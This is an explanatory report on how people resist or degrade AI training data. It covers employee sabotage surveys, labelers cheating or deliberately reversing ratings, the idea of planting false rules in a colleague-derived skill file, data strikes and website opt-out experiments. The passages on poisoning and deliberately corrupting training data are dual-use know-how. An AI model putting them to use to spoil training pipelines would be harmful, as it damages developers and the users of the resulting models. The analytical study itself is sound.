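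The previous year's survey, of 800 employees and 800 executives, gives a better idea of how common each act is. In it, 31% of the employees admitted to something that Writer classed as sabotage. According to Virtualization Review's *Enterprise AI Survey Shows Divisions, Tension & Sabotage* (2025), 27% had put company data into unapproved tools, 20% had used tools their employer didn't permit, and 16% had failed to report a leak. Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI* reports that only about one in ten had gone further, for example by doing worse work on purpose, manipulating performance figures or declining to use AI at all. It also quotes a retail data analyst who called outright sabotage rare and had more often seen teams return to manual methods or ignore an AI's recommendations without saying why.

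Fear of losing a job explains only part of this broadly defined sabotage. Angelo reports that 30% of those who admitted to it in the 2026 survey said they were afraid AI would take their job, or about 9% of all the employees surveyed. Others cited security risks, a loss of creativity or their company's poor AI strategy.

Writer also has a commercial interest in the subject. In its account of the survey, it warns that resistance and weak controls are holding companies back, then recommends its own product. This gives it a reason to prefer a wide definition and a high total, though it doesn't make the figures false. The sample is also unusual because Writer surveyed only employees who already used generative AI at work, which excluded people who had avoided it altogether.

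A different survey found even more resistance, and again most of it had little to do with training data. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a June 2026 survey of 1,005 US workers by Software Finder. Half of them said they were actively resisting new AI tools, and 45% gave fear of becoming replaceable as their reason for holding back. Another 13% had pretended to use an AI tool while doing the task by hand. Pretending is understandable when 60% of the executives in Writer's survey said they planned to lay off people who can't or won't use AI. It could also mislead a developer who treats usage logs as a record of how people work with AI, although the logs would harm a model only if they were used to train it.

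### Recording staff at Meta

Workers at Meta knew that their employer wanted to record them in order to train AI. In April 2026, the company announced the Model Capability Initiative, a programme to record the mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes of its US staff. Employees petitioned against it, and Meta then offered ways to pause the recording or obtain an exemption. Meta suspended the programme after a leak in June.

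Song and colleagues cite the reaction at Meta as a sign of how contested this kind of data collection can become, but they don't describe anyone there feeding the programme bad data. Signing a petition puts pressure on the company without changing the recordings. An employee who pauses the recorder or gets an exemption withholds her data openly, so the company knows it is missing. If she left the recorder on and clicked around aimlessly, she would degrade the data, and the company might have trouble telling this from ordinary distraction.

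Most workers have fewer options than Meta's staff had. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in which three-quarters of US firms said they collected data on their workers through monitoring tools. Of these firms, 90% didn't let workers opt out. Among Cullen and colleagues' own participants, 70% said their employer monitored their communications, and 26% said it took screenshots or recordings of their screens. Fewer than half had received any formal policy on what their employer could collect or how it could use the data.

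Workers who can't opt out have a harder time refusing openly and may find quieter methods more attractive, such as phoning a colleague instead of writing on a monitored channel.

### Copying a colleague's skill

An employer can also try to copy one person's expertise. In AI, a "skill" is a package of instructions, examples and scripts that an agent reads before attempting a task. According to Song and colleagues, a Chinese tool called COLLEAGUE.SKILL uses a person's workplace materials to create a skill that captures how she works and makes decisions. An agent can then follow it without her. People call this "distilling" a colleague, and some programmers responded by making "anti-distillation" tools, which are meant to keep a worker's real know-how out of the skill.

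Building a skill from one worker's emails threatens her more directly than adding her recordings to those of thousands of others. Suppose an account manager has learned that one group of customers will renew without a discount if she calls them a month early. An AI agent with a skill built from her emails might use that knowledge the day she leaves. She also has an unusual chance to protect herself, because she may be able to read the skill and see exactly what it reveals.

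She could leave out the advice about calling early, or replace it with a vague instruction such as "contact customers at a suitable time". The file may still look complete to her employer. If she writes that the customers always need a discount, an agent may follow the false rule at the company's expense.

The existence of anti-distillation tools shows that some people want to protect their expertise in this way, but not how many workers have used one on material their employer relied on. Someone might download such a tool as a protest or a joke, and even a worker who runs it on her own files may never hand in the result.

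### Evidence of spoiled data

Researchers have found that some workers say they would withhold their knowledge, and that some refuse to share it when they have a choice. To show that workers also degrade the data they provide, researchers would need to examine that data. They could tell one group of workers that recordings of their work will train an AI, tell a comparable group nothing, and give both the same tasks. If the informed group left out more steps or made more errors, the information would be the likely cause. An employer could also compare recordings from before and after it announced such a programme, although staff might work differently just because they knew they were being watched.

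The experiments so far haven't measured deliberate sabotage. Cullen and colleagues asked people whether they would do worse work under monitoring, but didn't measure the work. Song and colleagues let participants change the knowledge that the AI model had extracted from their answers. Seven of the 30 people in the AI group removed at least one point, as did eight of the 31 in the human group. Four people in the AI group edited a point, and nobody in the human group did. But participants made these changes before the researchers asked them to share anything, so the edits don't show whether people would spoil material that they knew was going to an AI.

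## How do paid labelers cheat, and is it sabotage?

Paid labelers cheat mainly to save time or earn more. They click at random, copy text, claim expertise they don't have, or have a chatbot do the work. At least one has admitted choosing bad answers to harm the models, but there is little evidence that many others do. Cheating to save time or earn more can damage the training data as much as deliberate sabotage.

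### What each kind of cheating does to the data

A labeler who picks at random between two answers will agree with a careful colleague about half the time. Her choices weaken the recorded preference but don't favour either answer. Always picking the first answer has the same effect if the software shuffles the order. But if the software always shows a newer model's answer first, the reward model may learn to favour that model's style.

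Labelers who give every item the same answer can be hard to spot when that answer is usually right. If 5% of the comments in a batch are abusive, a labeler who marks every comment as harmless is right 95% of the time, but a filter trained on her labels would never learn to recognise abuse.

Some labelers run several accounts. Developers often ask several labelers about the same item and take the majority answer. If three labelers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if one person runs two of the three accounts and gives the same answer on both, she decides every vote, and accuracy falls to 80%. The developer also sees more agreement and may trust the labels more.

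Sharing an account causes a different problem, because a qualified person can pass the entry test and then give the login to someone who would have failed it. It is hard to say how often either happens, since the people doing it try to hide who they are. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that freelancers on Scale AI's Outlier platform can face identity checks and screen monitoring, which should make account sharing harder. A privacy group filed five complaints about these practices in October 2026. Scale AI rejected the complaints, saying that it discloses the practices and that contributors agree to them.

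False credentials matter most when the buyer can't check the answers. If someone with no medical training ranks two diagnoses, she may choose the one that reads better. A reward model trained on her choices learns to score diagnoses by how well they are written rather than by whether they are correct.

Copying was common in an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers to summarise the abstracts of medical papers and recorded their keystrokes. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries and often reused large parts of the original abstract. A model trained on such summaries would learn to copy sentences rather than condense them.

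Cheating with a chatbot has a more mixed effect. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports a second experiment, on Prolific, in which summaries apparently written by a chatbot kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for those apparently written by people. The apparent chatbot summaries were also much more alike. Each one may therefore have been better than the worker's own would have been, but the collection contained less variety for a model to learn from. The developer also pays a person's rate for an answer that an AI model could have supplied far more cheaply.

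Chatbots can also change people's opinions on questions with no single right answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 people labeled text on such questions, some of them after seeing an AI model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers tested AI models against these labels, the models looked better than they were. On some labels, a standard accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1 rose by as much as 0.56. If a labeler secretly consults a chatbot, her answers could shift in the same way, and the developer wouldn't know to allow for it.

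### How common is chatbot use?

In a 2023 experiment on Mechanical Turk, Veselovsky and his colleagues trained a classifier to tell summaries written before ChatGPT existed from summaries written by ChatGPT. It identified between 33% and 46% of the workers' new summaries as a chatbot's work, depending on how certain they required it to be. The sample was tiny, and they chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

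In the Prolific experiment a few weeks later, the researchers estimated that about a third of 168 summaries were written with a chatbot. They then tried to discourage chatbot use among another 720 people. The estimate was 27.6% for people given no instructions about chatbots, and 15.9% for those who were directly asked not to use one and saw the abstract as an image that couldn't be copied. Of 31 workers whose summaries carried near-certain signs of a chatbot, only 11 admitted using one.

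By the summer of 2025, how many paid workers used chatbots depended heavily on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and found that chatbot use ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. These figures are estimates, because they inferred chatbot use largely from records of copying and pasting.

The largest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), observed chatbot use more directly. It drew on the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, along with records of the studies they had completed. An AI model judged whether conversations held during a study had helped with it. These workers made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, and ChatGPT had helped with 7,100 of them,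 or 1%. The rate didn't rise over time.

About 68% of the 408 workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but most did so rarely. Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.4%.

Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 other Prolific workers. When asked directly, 11% said they had used AI on a study, and an indirect method that concealed individual answers gave 14%. Both figures look low, because about 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly, and if those weekly users behaved like the 408, about 43% of the whole sample would have used it on a study. Some workers may have forgotten, or may not have counted using AI for a single question.

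The 1% figure could be too low, because it covers only ChatGPT use, and about three-quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. It also comes from ordinary research studies. Contractors who write long answers for AI laboratories do work closer to the summarising task, where chatbots save more effort, so their rate could be much higher.

In a survey reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected written answers online had seen signs of chatbot use. This doesn't show how many answers involved a chatbot, since a researcher could say yes after seeing one suspicious answer. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, though nobody had told them not to.

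### Spam at Scale AI and dismissals at OpenAI's contractors

Reporting on commercial projects gives few numbers but shows that AI companies have the same problem. Sam Blum of the business magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a Scale AI project to train Google's models. According to Futurism's account, the project was supposed to use experts, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors with doubtful qualifications flooded it with gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes", which came from a rival's chatbot. Many were still paid.

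In September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported that contractors training OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents. According to one document, the projects could include more than ten thousand people. One contractor reported seeing colleagues use AI "all the time" and said it was the quickest way to get dismissed. There is no public count of the dismissals, and OpenAI declined to comment. Two of the three contractors worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one to complete a task.

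One contractor shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They told Cox they had "just needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the job. This sounds like someone trying to get through the work, with no particular wish to damage ChatGPT.

### Why cheating pays

Many labelers earn a fixed amount per task, so they earn more by working faster. The summaries on Mechanical Turk paid $1 each and took about four minutes, which works out to $15 an hour. Someone who used a chatbot to finish each one in a minute would earn $60 an hour for as long as the work lasted. Hourly pay removes this gain, although a chatbot still saves the labeler effort.

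Unpaid hours add to the pressure. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, workers in five countries said that Outlier mostly didn't pay them for training and meetings. A language specialist in Portugal said that counting this time would bring the pay below the minimum wage. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on US data workers, lists low wages, time spent waiting for work and sudden loss of access to work among their problems.

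Workers who think their job may end soon have less future income to lose if they are caught cheating. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television worker describes joining an AI training project that was meant to last two months at 20 hours a week. It gave her 10 hours a week for two weeks, then closed one morning without notice, so she got about 20 hours of work instead of about 170. Pay can also fall. After Mercor scrapped a project called Musen, it offered some of the contractors another at $16 an hour. One who accepted told Business Insider that the tasks were the same "but for $5 less an hour".

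The chance of losing pay for any one piece of work can also be tiny. Researchers on Prolific paid for 99.6% of the submissions that ChatGPT had helped with, almost exactly the same share as for other submissions. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 such submissions where the study's instructions clearly banned AI and a payment decision had been made, and the researchers running those studies paid for all of them.

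### Does payment itself spoil the data?

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (also titled *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*) that relying on money to motivate workers can make the data worse. They say that payment weakens people's interest in a task for its own sake, and that splitting the work into small, repetitive pieces hides its purpose. Quality then falls, so the platform adds bonuses and tighter controls, which weaken that interest further. Eventually workers care only about finishing, which is fastest with a chatbot.

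The paper relies on earlier research, including an experiment with preschool children who liked drawing. Children promised a reward for drawing chose to draw less afterward than the others did, and their pictures were rated slightly lower. Santy and colleagues also note that Wikipedia gets good work from unpaid volunteers. They want developers to collect more data through games and other activities that people enjoy.

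But the children already liked drawing, while many labelers never enjoyed labeling. Bisma Farooq, an Indian journalist who annotated data for Invisible Technologies, told the Reuters Institute that she took the work to pay her bills and had an "existential crisis" when she started, so pay can't have destroyed an earlier interest in it. Her account does support what Santy and colleagues say about repetitive work. She found the competition for tasks exhausting and the work bad for her creativity, and she stopped doing it.

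The measurements also give the argument mixed support. Sehgal and colleagues found more chatbot use in studies that paid more, even after controlling for study length. That fits the argument, but better-paid studies may also be harder. Chatbot use was also more common in longer studies. This is hard to explain if tiny tasks are the main cause, although longer studies offer more chances to use a chatbot. Chatbot use did not grow over three years, though it probably would have if the cycle that Santy and colleagues describe were under way across Prolific.

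Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for the same five-minute survey on both Prolific and Mechanical Turk, so neither being paid nor the amount can explain the large gap between the two sites. The sites may attract different people or check them differently. Santy and colleagues could reply that Mechanical Turk is further through the cycle, but nobody has shown this.

Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) are working on a better test. In *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, they plan to recruit about 3,000 people on Prolific for tasks that include data labeling, and to randomly vary the base pay, the bonus, the obstacles to using AI and the penalty for using it. If higher pay increases chatbot use among otherwise similar people, the case against relying on money will be much stronger. For now, there is better evidence that dull work and weak checks encourage cheating than that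 payment itself does.

### When checks punish honest work

Quality checks can make honest work less worthwhile. A rater named Stackhouse, who helped train Google's chatbot Bard, told Fortune (2023) that an AI flagged raters for spending too long on their tasks. Google disputed this. If he was right, a rater could get into trouble for taking the time to look up a doubtful medical claim, while one who guessed would not.

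Checking labelers' answers for agreement can have a similar effect. If a labeler is scored on whether her answers match her colleagues', she does best by guessing what they will say, even when she thinks they are wrong. A chatbot's answer may be a good guess, especially if her colleagues use the same chatbot.

Companies and researchers can also mistake honest work for a chatbot's. Reviewers of OpenAI contractors' work look for repeated words, certain punctuation and very quick completion. They are told not to explain their suspicions, because cheats could then hide the signs, but this also leaves an honest worker who writes fast and fluently unable to defend herself. The researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues relied on similar clues, and 17 of the 44 who had seen signs of chatbot use had rejected submissions. Scale AI has made such mistakes. According to TechRepublic's *Scale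 AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the company's spreadsheets marked some workers as "cheating" and listed others as "mistakenly banned".

Some rules may forbid help that improves the work. Veselovsky and his colleagues warn against treating all chatbot use as cheating, and ask whether text written with a spellchecker should count as synthetic. In their Prolific experiment, people told directly not to use a chatbot wrote summaries with fewer essential keywords, even among summaries that appeared to be their own.

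### How much of it is sabotage?

Cox also interviewed a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and admitted to sabotage. The contractor sometimes chose the worst answers on purpose to harm the models' training, and at other times chose at random without paying attention. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating answers too, but said "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse" (quoted in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI*, 2026).

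This is direct evidence of intent, but it comes from one anonymous person, and nobody has published an analysis of their ratings. Other labelers who worry about replacing themselves say they keep working. Katie Williams, a video editor who captions and rates clips for Mercor, jokes that she is training AI to take her job. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a car journalist who lost his job in 2024, critiques AI-written news articles for the same company. He told the Wall Street Journal, according to Futurism, that AI wouldn't stop if he did. The saboteur had a similar doubt about their own influence but still spoiled the ratings.

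Most of the cheating described here therefore degrades the models at worst, rather than poisoning them. Even the saboteur seems to have wanted to make the models worse in general, without any particular fault in mind.

The developer may not be able to tell from the results whether some labelers guessed or deliberately reversed their choices. Suppose careful labelers prefer the better of two answers 90% of the time. The table shows how each behavior would change the recorded preference and the gap between the two answers' scores in the usual reward model.

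| Labelers | Recorded preference for the better answer | Gap in scores |
|---|---:|---:|
| All careful | 90% | 2.2 |
| 10% guess | 86% | 1.8 |
| 20% guess | 82% | 1.5 |
| 10% reverse their choices | 82% | 1.5 |

One saboteur does as much damage as two people who guess, because half the guesses are right. If there are more than twice as many guessers as saboteurs, the guessers do more harm in total.

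A labeler's record on comparisons where the developer already knows the better answer can help distinguish guessing from sabotage. A guesser would be right about half the time, and a saboteur much less often. Someone who alternates between guessing and sabotage, as Cox's contractor did, would be harder to identify.

A labeler who uses a chatbot usually wants her answers to be good enough to pass, so she has even less reason to want the model to fail. But her mistakes can hurt the developer more than guesses would, because labelers who use the same chatbot repeat its errors, and the reward model learns them.

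## How much does a model suffer when people withhold their data?

A model usually gets only slightly worse when a random tenth of its contributors withhold their data, because the others supply much the same examples. It can get much worse when the only people who know how to do something withhold theirs. Real protests have mostly deprived companies of visitors rather than training data, so the best evidence comes from simulations and from experiments with small language models.

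### Data as labour

The idea of a data strike grew out of an argument that supplying data is a kind of work. The computer scientist Lanier and the economist Weyl proposed treating people's data as labour instead of as capital that technology companies own. They traced the proposal to Lanier's 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*, in which he imagined companies paying people for their posts and other online contributions. Their paper with three co-authors, *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018), argued that treating data as free weakens people's incentive to supply it. They hoped that competition, regulation or a "data labor movement" could offset the power of the few companies that collect most of it.

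Internet users had acted together before. *Why Facebook users' "strikes" don't work (and how can we fix them)?* (casilli.fr, 2018) mentions a 2009 strike by users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, over its terms of service, and a 2015 revolt by Reddit users in support of a dismissed employee.

*Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) distinguishes a boycott, in which people stop using a service as customers, from a data strike, in which they stop supplying it with data. Someone who keeps buying from an online shop, but browses in a private window and never leaves a review, is striking without boycotting. Someone who stops shopping there is boycotting, and nearly always striking too, because the shop no longer records what she does.

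A data strike works more slowly than a boycott, which cuts the company's sales straight away. The strike makes the company's recommendations or search results worse, which may reduce sales or eventually drive other users away. But it is easier to join, since nobody has to give up the service. An employee whose work trains an AI has no purchases to withdraw from her employer, so unless she also stops working, her protest can only work through the data.

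### A simulated strike against a film recommender

Vincent and colleagues simulated both kinds of protest with MovieLens, a public collection of one-to-five-star film ratings. The smaller of their two datasets has 1 million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people, and the larger has 20 times as many ratings. The researchers chose groups of people at random, removed all their ratings, trained a recommender on the rest and measured how well it did. They repeated this for each group size, 250 times with the smaller dataset and 40 times with the larger one.

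To measure "surfaced hits", the researchers hide a fifth of the ratings from the recommender. Suppose ten of one viewer's ratings are hidden, and she gave six of those films at least four stars. These six are her hits. The recommender ranks the ten films, and the researchers count how many of its top six are hits. If five are, it has surfaced five of her six hits. They then add up the results for all viewers.

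People who boycott contribute no surfaced hits, because they no longer see recommendations. People who only strike still get recommendations, but the system has no data on their tastes, so it ranks films by average rating. The table shows the results for the smaller dataset.

| Situation | Hits surfaced |
|---|---:|
| Nobody protests | 77.4% |
| 30% strike | 76.7% |
| Everyone gets the same ranking, by average rating | about 76.0% |
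| 30% boycott and strike | 53.9% |

The boycott did far more damage, nearly all of it from losing customers. If 30% of viewers leave and 30% of the hits are lost as a result, 77.4% falls to 54.2% even if the recommender is as good as before. The missing data lowers it by only about another 0.3 points.

### Did a 30% strike halve the system's accuracy?

MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) reported that a strike by 30% of users could halve a film recommender's accuracy. In the 2019 simulation, a strike of that size reduced surfaced hits by 0.7 points, or less than 1%.

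The 50% is a share of the benefit of personalisation. A personalised recommender surfaced about 1.4 points more hits than a ranking by average rating, and the strike removed half of that advantage. With the larger dataset, a 30% strike removed 37.0% of the advantage.

Vincent and colleagues argue that the small advantage can be worth a great deal. They cite a Netflix estimate that personalised recommendations get two to four times as much engagement as unpersonalised ones and are worth $1 billion. Their measure may also understate the differences a viewer would notice between recommenders, because it only tests how well a system ranks films that people chose to watch and rate. People rate most of those films highly, so even a random order finds about 62% of the hits. Still, nobody has shown that losing half of the advantage on this measure would halve what personalisation is worth to a company.

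Most of the lost benefit was the strikers' own. They made up 30% of users and gave up all their personalised recommendations, which accounts for roughly 30 of the 50 points lost in the smaller dataset and 30 of the 37 lost in the larger one. People who didn't strike lost 25.4% of their benefit in the smaller dataset but only 4.2% in the larger one, where many other viewers had similar tastes. In the larger dataset, 77% of users had to strike before the remaining users lost as much as non-strikers did in the smaller dataset when 30% went on strike.

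This matters for people whose work trains a model that serves somebody else. When a call-centre agent withholds her recordings, the automated agent's customers may get worse service. The closest equivalent in the film simulation is the loss to people who didn't strike, so its headline figures probably overstate what workers could achieve with a strike of the same size.

Quartz calculated that even a 30% strike would take about 55 million Netflix subscribers. Vincent and colleagues considered 30% realistic because surveys in Europe and the US had found that 28% to 35% of consumers had boycotted a product or deliberately bought one for political reasons. But those people took part in many different campaigns, and a data strike needs them all to join the same one.

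### When the strikers have something in common

The researchers also simulated strikes by half the members of a group, such as women or horror fans. These strikes mainly affected the other half.

| Half of this group strikes | Change in hits for the other half | Change in hits for everyone else |
|---|---:|---:|
| Men | −0.71% | −0.64% |
| Women | −0.38% | −0.09% |
| Horror fans | −0.24% | −0.03% |
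| Under-18s | −0.27% | −0.03% |

Men supplied three-quarters of the ratings, so a strike by half of them made the recommender system worse for almost everyone. Horror fans supplied only about 5%, so their strike hardly affected other viewers, but it left the system with fewer ratings for learning what horror fans like.

A strike like this could help a rival film site attract horror fans, but it also hurts the people most like the strikers. Vincent and colleagues point out that women may hesitate to join a strike for women's benefit if it makes an important service worse for other women. The percentages are tiny, though, and not every group had the expected effect. When half of the artists went on strike, recommendations for the other artists improved slightly.

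### Giving the data to a competitor

*Data Leverage* (2020), presented at a conference in 2021, describes three ways for the public to put pressure on a technology company through data: withholding or deleting it (a data strike), poisoning it, and giving it to a competitor. Poisoning here includes supplying meaningless data that degrades a model as well as making coordinated changes meant to steer it. MIT Technology Review gives the example of AdNauseam, a browser extension that clicks on every advertisement its user sees and so obscures what she likes.

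In the framework, "conscious data contribution" means giving data to a competitor. For example, someone unhappy with Facebook might upload her photos to Tumblr. She can do this without deleting anything from Facebook, since both companies can use the same photos. Losing a little data hardly affects a large company, but a small one may gain a lot from receiving it.

Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, simulated a large company with a full dataset and a small one with only what protesters gave it. They compared the two on four tasks: predicting film ratings, recommending Pinterest images, classifying photographs and detecting abusive comments. They calculated how far the small company had caught up as

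(S − B) / (L − B),

where S is the small company's performance, L is the large company's, and B is a baseline with very little data or no personalisation. If the baseline is right 50% of the time, the large company 100% and the small company 70%, the small company has closed 20 of the 50 points, or 40% of the gap.

The next table gives the smallest share of contributors that closed a given part of the gap. The researchers tested only a few shares, such as 5%, 10% and 20%, so the true thresholds may be lower.

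| Task | To close 50% of the gap | To close 80% | To close 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pinterest images | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Film ratings | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Photographs | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Abusive comments | 5% | 20% | 40% |

With 20% of the data, the small company classified 84% of photographs correctly, and its film predictions were about as accurate as the best available in 2008. If 30% of people also deleted their data from the large company, that closed at most another 5% of the gap.

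For the two recommendation tasks, however, these results apply only to the people who contributed data. The small company had no data on anyone else's tastes, so when Vincent and Hecht tested its recommendations for everyone, performance rose only in proportion to the share of people who contributed. The simulations also used models that are cheap to train, and Vincent and Hecht note that a small company may be unable to afford the most expensive models even if it has the data.

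Giving data to a rival company suits people who object to one company's conduct and prefer the rival's. It doesn't help a bookkeeper who fears that an AI will do her job, because the rival could use recordings of her work to build one too. If her employer owns the recordings, she also may not be free to give them to anyone.

### Why a random tenth of the data matters so little

A learning curve plots a model's performance against the amount of data it trains on. Vincent and Hecht cite studies of translation, image recognition and several simpler methods in which the curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. A small strike against a company with plenty of data lowers its model's performance only slightly, because the company is on the flat part of the curve.

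A simple formula shows how this works. Suppose a model's avoidable error, the part that more data could remove, is

E = C × D^(−β),

where D is the amount of data, C is a constant, and β measures how fast the error falls as data grows. If people withhold a random share s of the data, the error is multiplied by (1 − s)^(−β). The table works this out for two illustrative values of β.

| Share withheld at random | Rise in avoidable error if β = 0.3 | Rise if β = 0.1 |
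|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 30% | 11% | 4% |
| 50% | 23% | 7% |
| 90% | 100% | 26% |

Even if half of all contributors strike, the error rises by less than a quarter. The developer can make up for a strike by 10% of contributors by collecting 11% more data from everyone else.

The result is very different if the strikers are the only source of a skill. Suppose a bank has 100,000 recordings of customer calls, and in 100 of them staff close the account of someone who has died. Ten specialists handle all the calls of this kind, and each made ten of the 100 recordings. Assume that a model trained on n recordings of this task gets it wrong in a fraction n^(−0.3) of cases, and that it always fails with none.

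| Who withholds | Recordings of the task left | Error on the task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 100 | 25% |
| A random tenth of all staff | 90 | 26% |
| Five of the ten specialists | 50 | 31% |
| Nine of the ten specialists | 10 | 50% |
| All ten specialists | 0 | 100% |

The ten specialists withhold just 0.1% of the bank's recordings, but this makes the model useless for calls about customers who have died. If one call in a thousand is of this kind, the average error over all calls rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a developer who looks only at the average would miss the problem.

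The strike's effect also depends heavily on whether the last specialist joins. When nine withhold their recordings, the tenth's are enough for the model to handle half the cases. *Labor as Capital* similarly explains why one worker gains little by holding back when a colleague reveals the same knowledge. The bank may not need even the tenth specialist's recordings if the procedure is in a manual or the model has already learned enough from other banks' published guidance.

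### Putting a value on one person's data

Contributors who want to bargain need some idea of what their data is worth. The obvious method is to retrain the model without one person's data and see how much worse it gets, but this undervalues people who know the same things. Suppose Ana and Ben both know how to close an account, and only Carla knows how to detect a certain fraud. Knowing how to close an account adds 6 points to the model's score whether one or both of them contribute, and knowing how to detect the fraud adds 4. Removing only Ana's data or only Ben's doesn't lower the score, because the other's remains, so the method values both at zero. The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average of what a person's data adds across every order in which the three could join. Ana adds 6 points in the half of those orders where she comes before Ben and nothing in the rest, so her value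 is 3. Ben's is also 3 and Carla's is 4, so together they account for all 10 points.

The developer loses nothing if Ana strikes alone, whatever her Shapley value, but it loses 6 points if Ben joins her. The Shapley value is therefore more useful for dividing a payment than for predicting the effect of one person's strike.

Calculating it exactly also takes a lot of computation, because someone has to train a model on every possible combination of contributors. With twenty contributors, there are more than a million combinations. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* that developers of language models more often use estimates that require no retraining, but that these can be inaccurate. Even perfect estimates wouldn't give contributors much power if the developer could do without their data. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language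 Models* (2026) makes this point about publishers, who may have little to bargain with if AI companies can forgo licences.

### What happens when websites opt out?

Fan and colleagues tested what language models lose when websites refuse to supply data. Since mid-2023, many site owners have used a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies' programs not to copy their pages. The researchers took a large collection of educational web pages and removed those from sites that had refused at least one of these programs by January 2025. This cut the text by 8%. News, science and health sites were among those that lost the most pages.

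They then trained models of 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, with and without the pages from these sites. The model trained on everything averaged 42.5% across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the model trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8%. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, the average was 42.6%. These differences are too small to mean much.

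Every model trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the models that lost some sites trained on more text from others, much as a developer would replace striking contributors. Copies of the missing articles also remained elsewhere. Fan and colleagues found long passages from the New York Times in pages that had republished them. They think these copies, along with other sources of the same facts, explain why removing the news sites made so little difference.

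The model trained without the opted-out sites was worse at facts that usually appear in tables or lists, and at rejecting false claims written to deceive a model. It also did slightly worse on questions about events in New York Times articles.

The clearest loss was in medicine. In another experiment, the researchers took a model that had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from sites that allowed it, and trained it on 100 billion more. Including pages from major medical sites that had opted out raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on facts about science and public health from 44.5% to 46.9%. With much less training, including the pages didn't improve the biomedical score, so specialist sources may matter more once a model has learned the basics.

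As in the bank example, the average barely changed but performance in one specialism fell. These results may not hold for much larger models, which Fan and colleagues couldn't afford to train. They also don't show what would happen if publishers stopped producing openly available news altogether, because other sites would then have nothing to republish.

### Can developers do without the strikers?

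The simulated strikers deleted all their past data, and the company retrained its model without it. Real strikers usually can't force a company to do either, although some laws give people a right to have personal data erased. A website's refusal to be copied also doesn't affect copies that already exist. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, has material going back to 2008 and respected only the refusals in place when it copied each page. As RTÉ reported, the large laboratories have already trained on most of the public internet. A strike now would mainly affect what they can learn about new events, new software and work that nobody has yet recorded.

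Developers can replace some of the missing data with AI-generated text. For tasks that a computer can check, they can also train on a model's own successful attempts, as the developers of NorthCUA did. If the people who used to demonstrate such tasks went on strike, a developer could spend more on computing instead.

Expert judgement and a company's unwritten rules are harder to replace, and developers still pay people for them. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) cites a September 2025 report that the recruitment company Mercor had annualised revenue of $450 million and was in talks to raise money at a $10 billion valuation. OpenAI's large contractor projects and Meta's recording of its own staff, both in 2026, also suggest that data from the public internet isn't enough.

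Strong demand for experts as a group doesn't give any one of them much power. If an accountant refuses a recording job, Mercor can offer it to another accountant. She would have more power if most accountants in her specialty refused together, but that is hard to arrange among freelancers who may never meet.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes organisations to bargain for such groups. It argues that because copying information costs almost nothing, competition pushes its price towards zero, and people who produce it can't earn a fair return alone. Under the proposal, producers in fields such as medicine, journalism and academic research would pool their data, negotiate terms for its use, and stop AI companies from getting the same material by another route. The paper describes competition law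 as perhaps the most basic obstacle, because regulators may treat joint bargaining as anticompetitive. It also concedes that workers' organisations could become cartels that harm the market.

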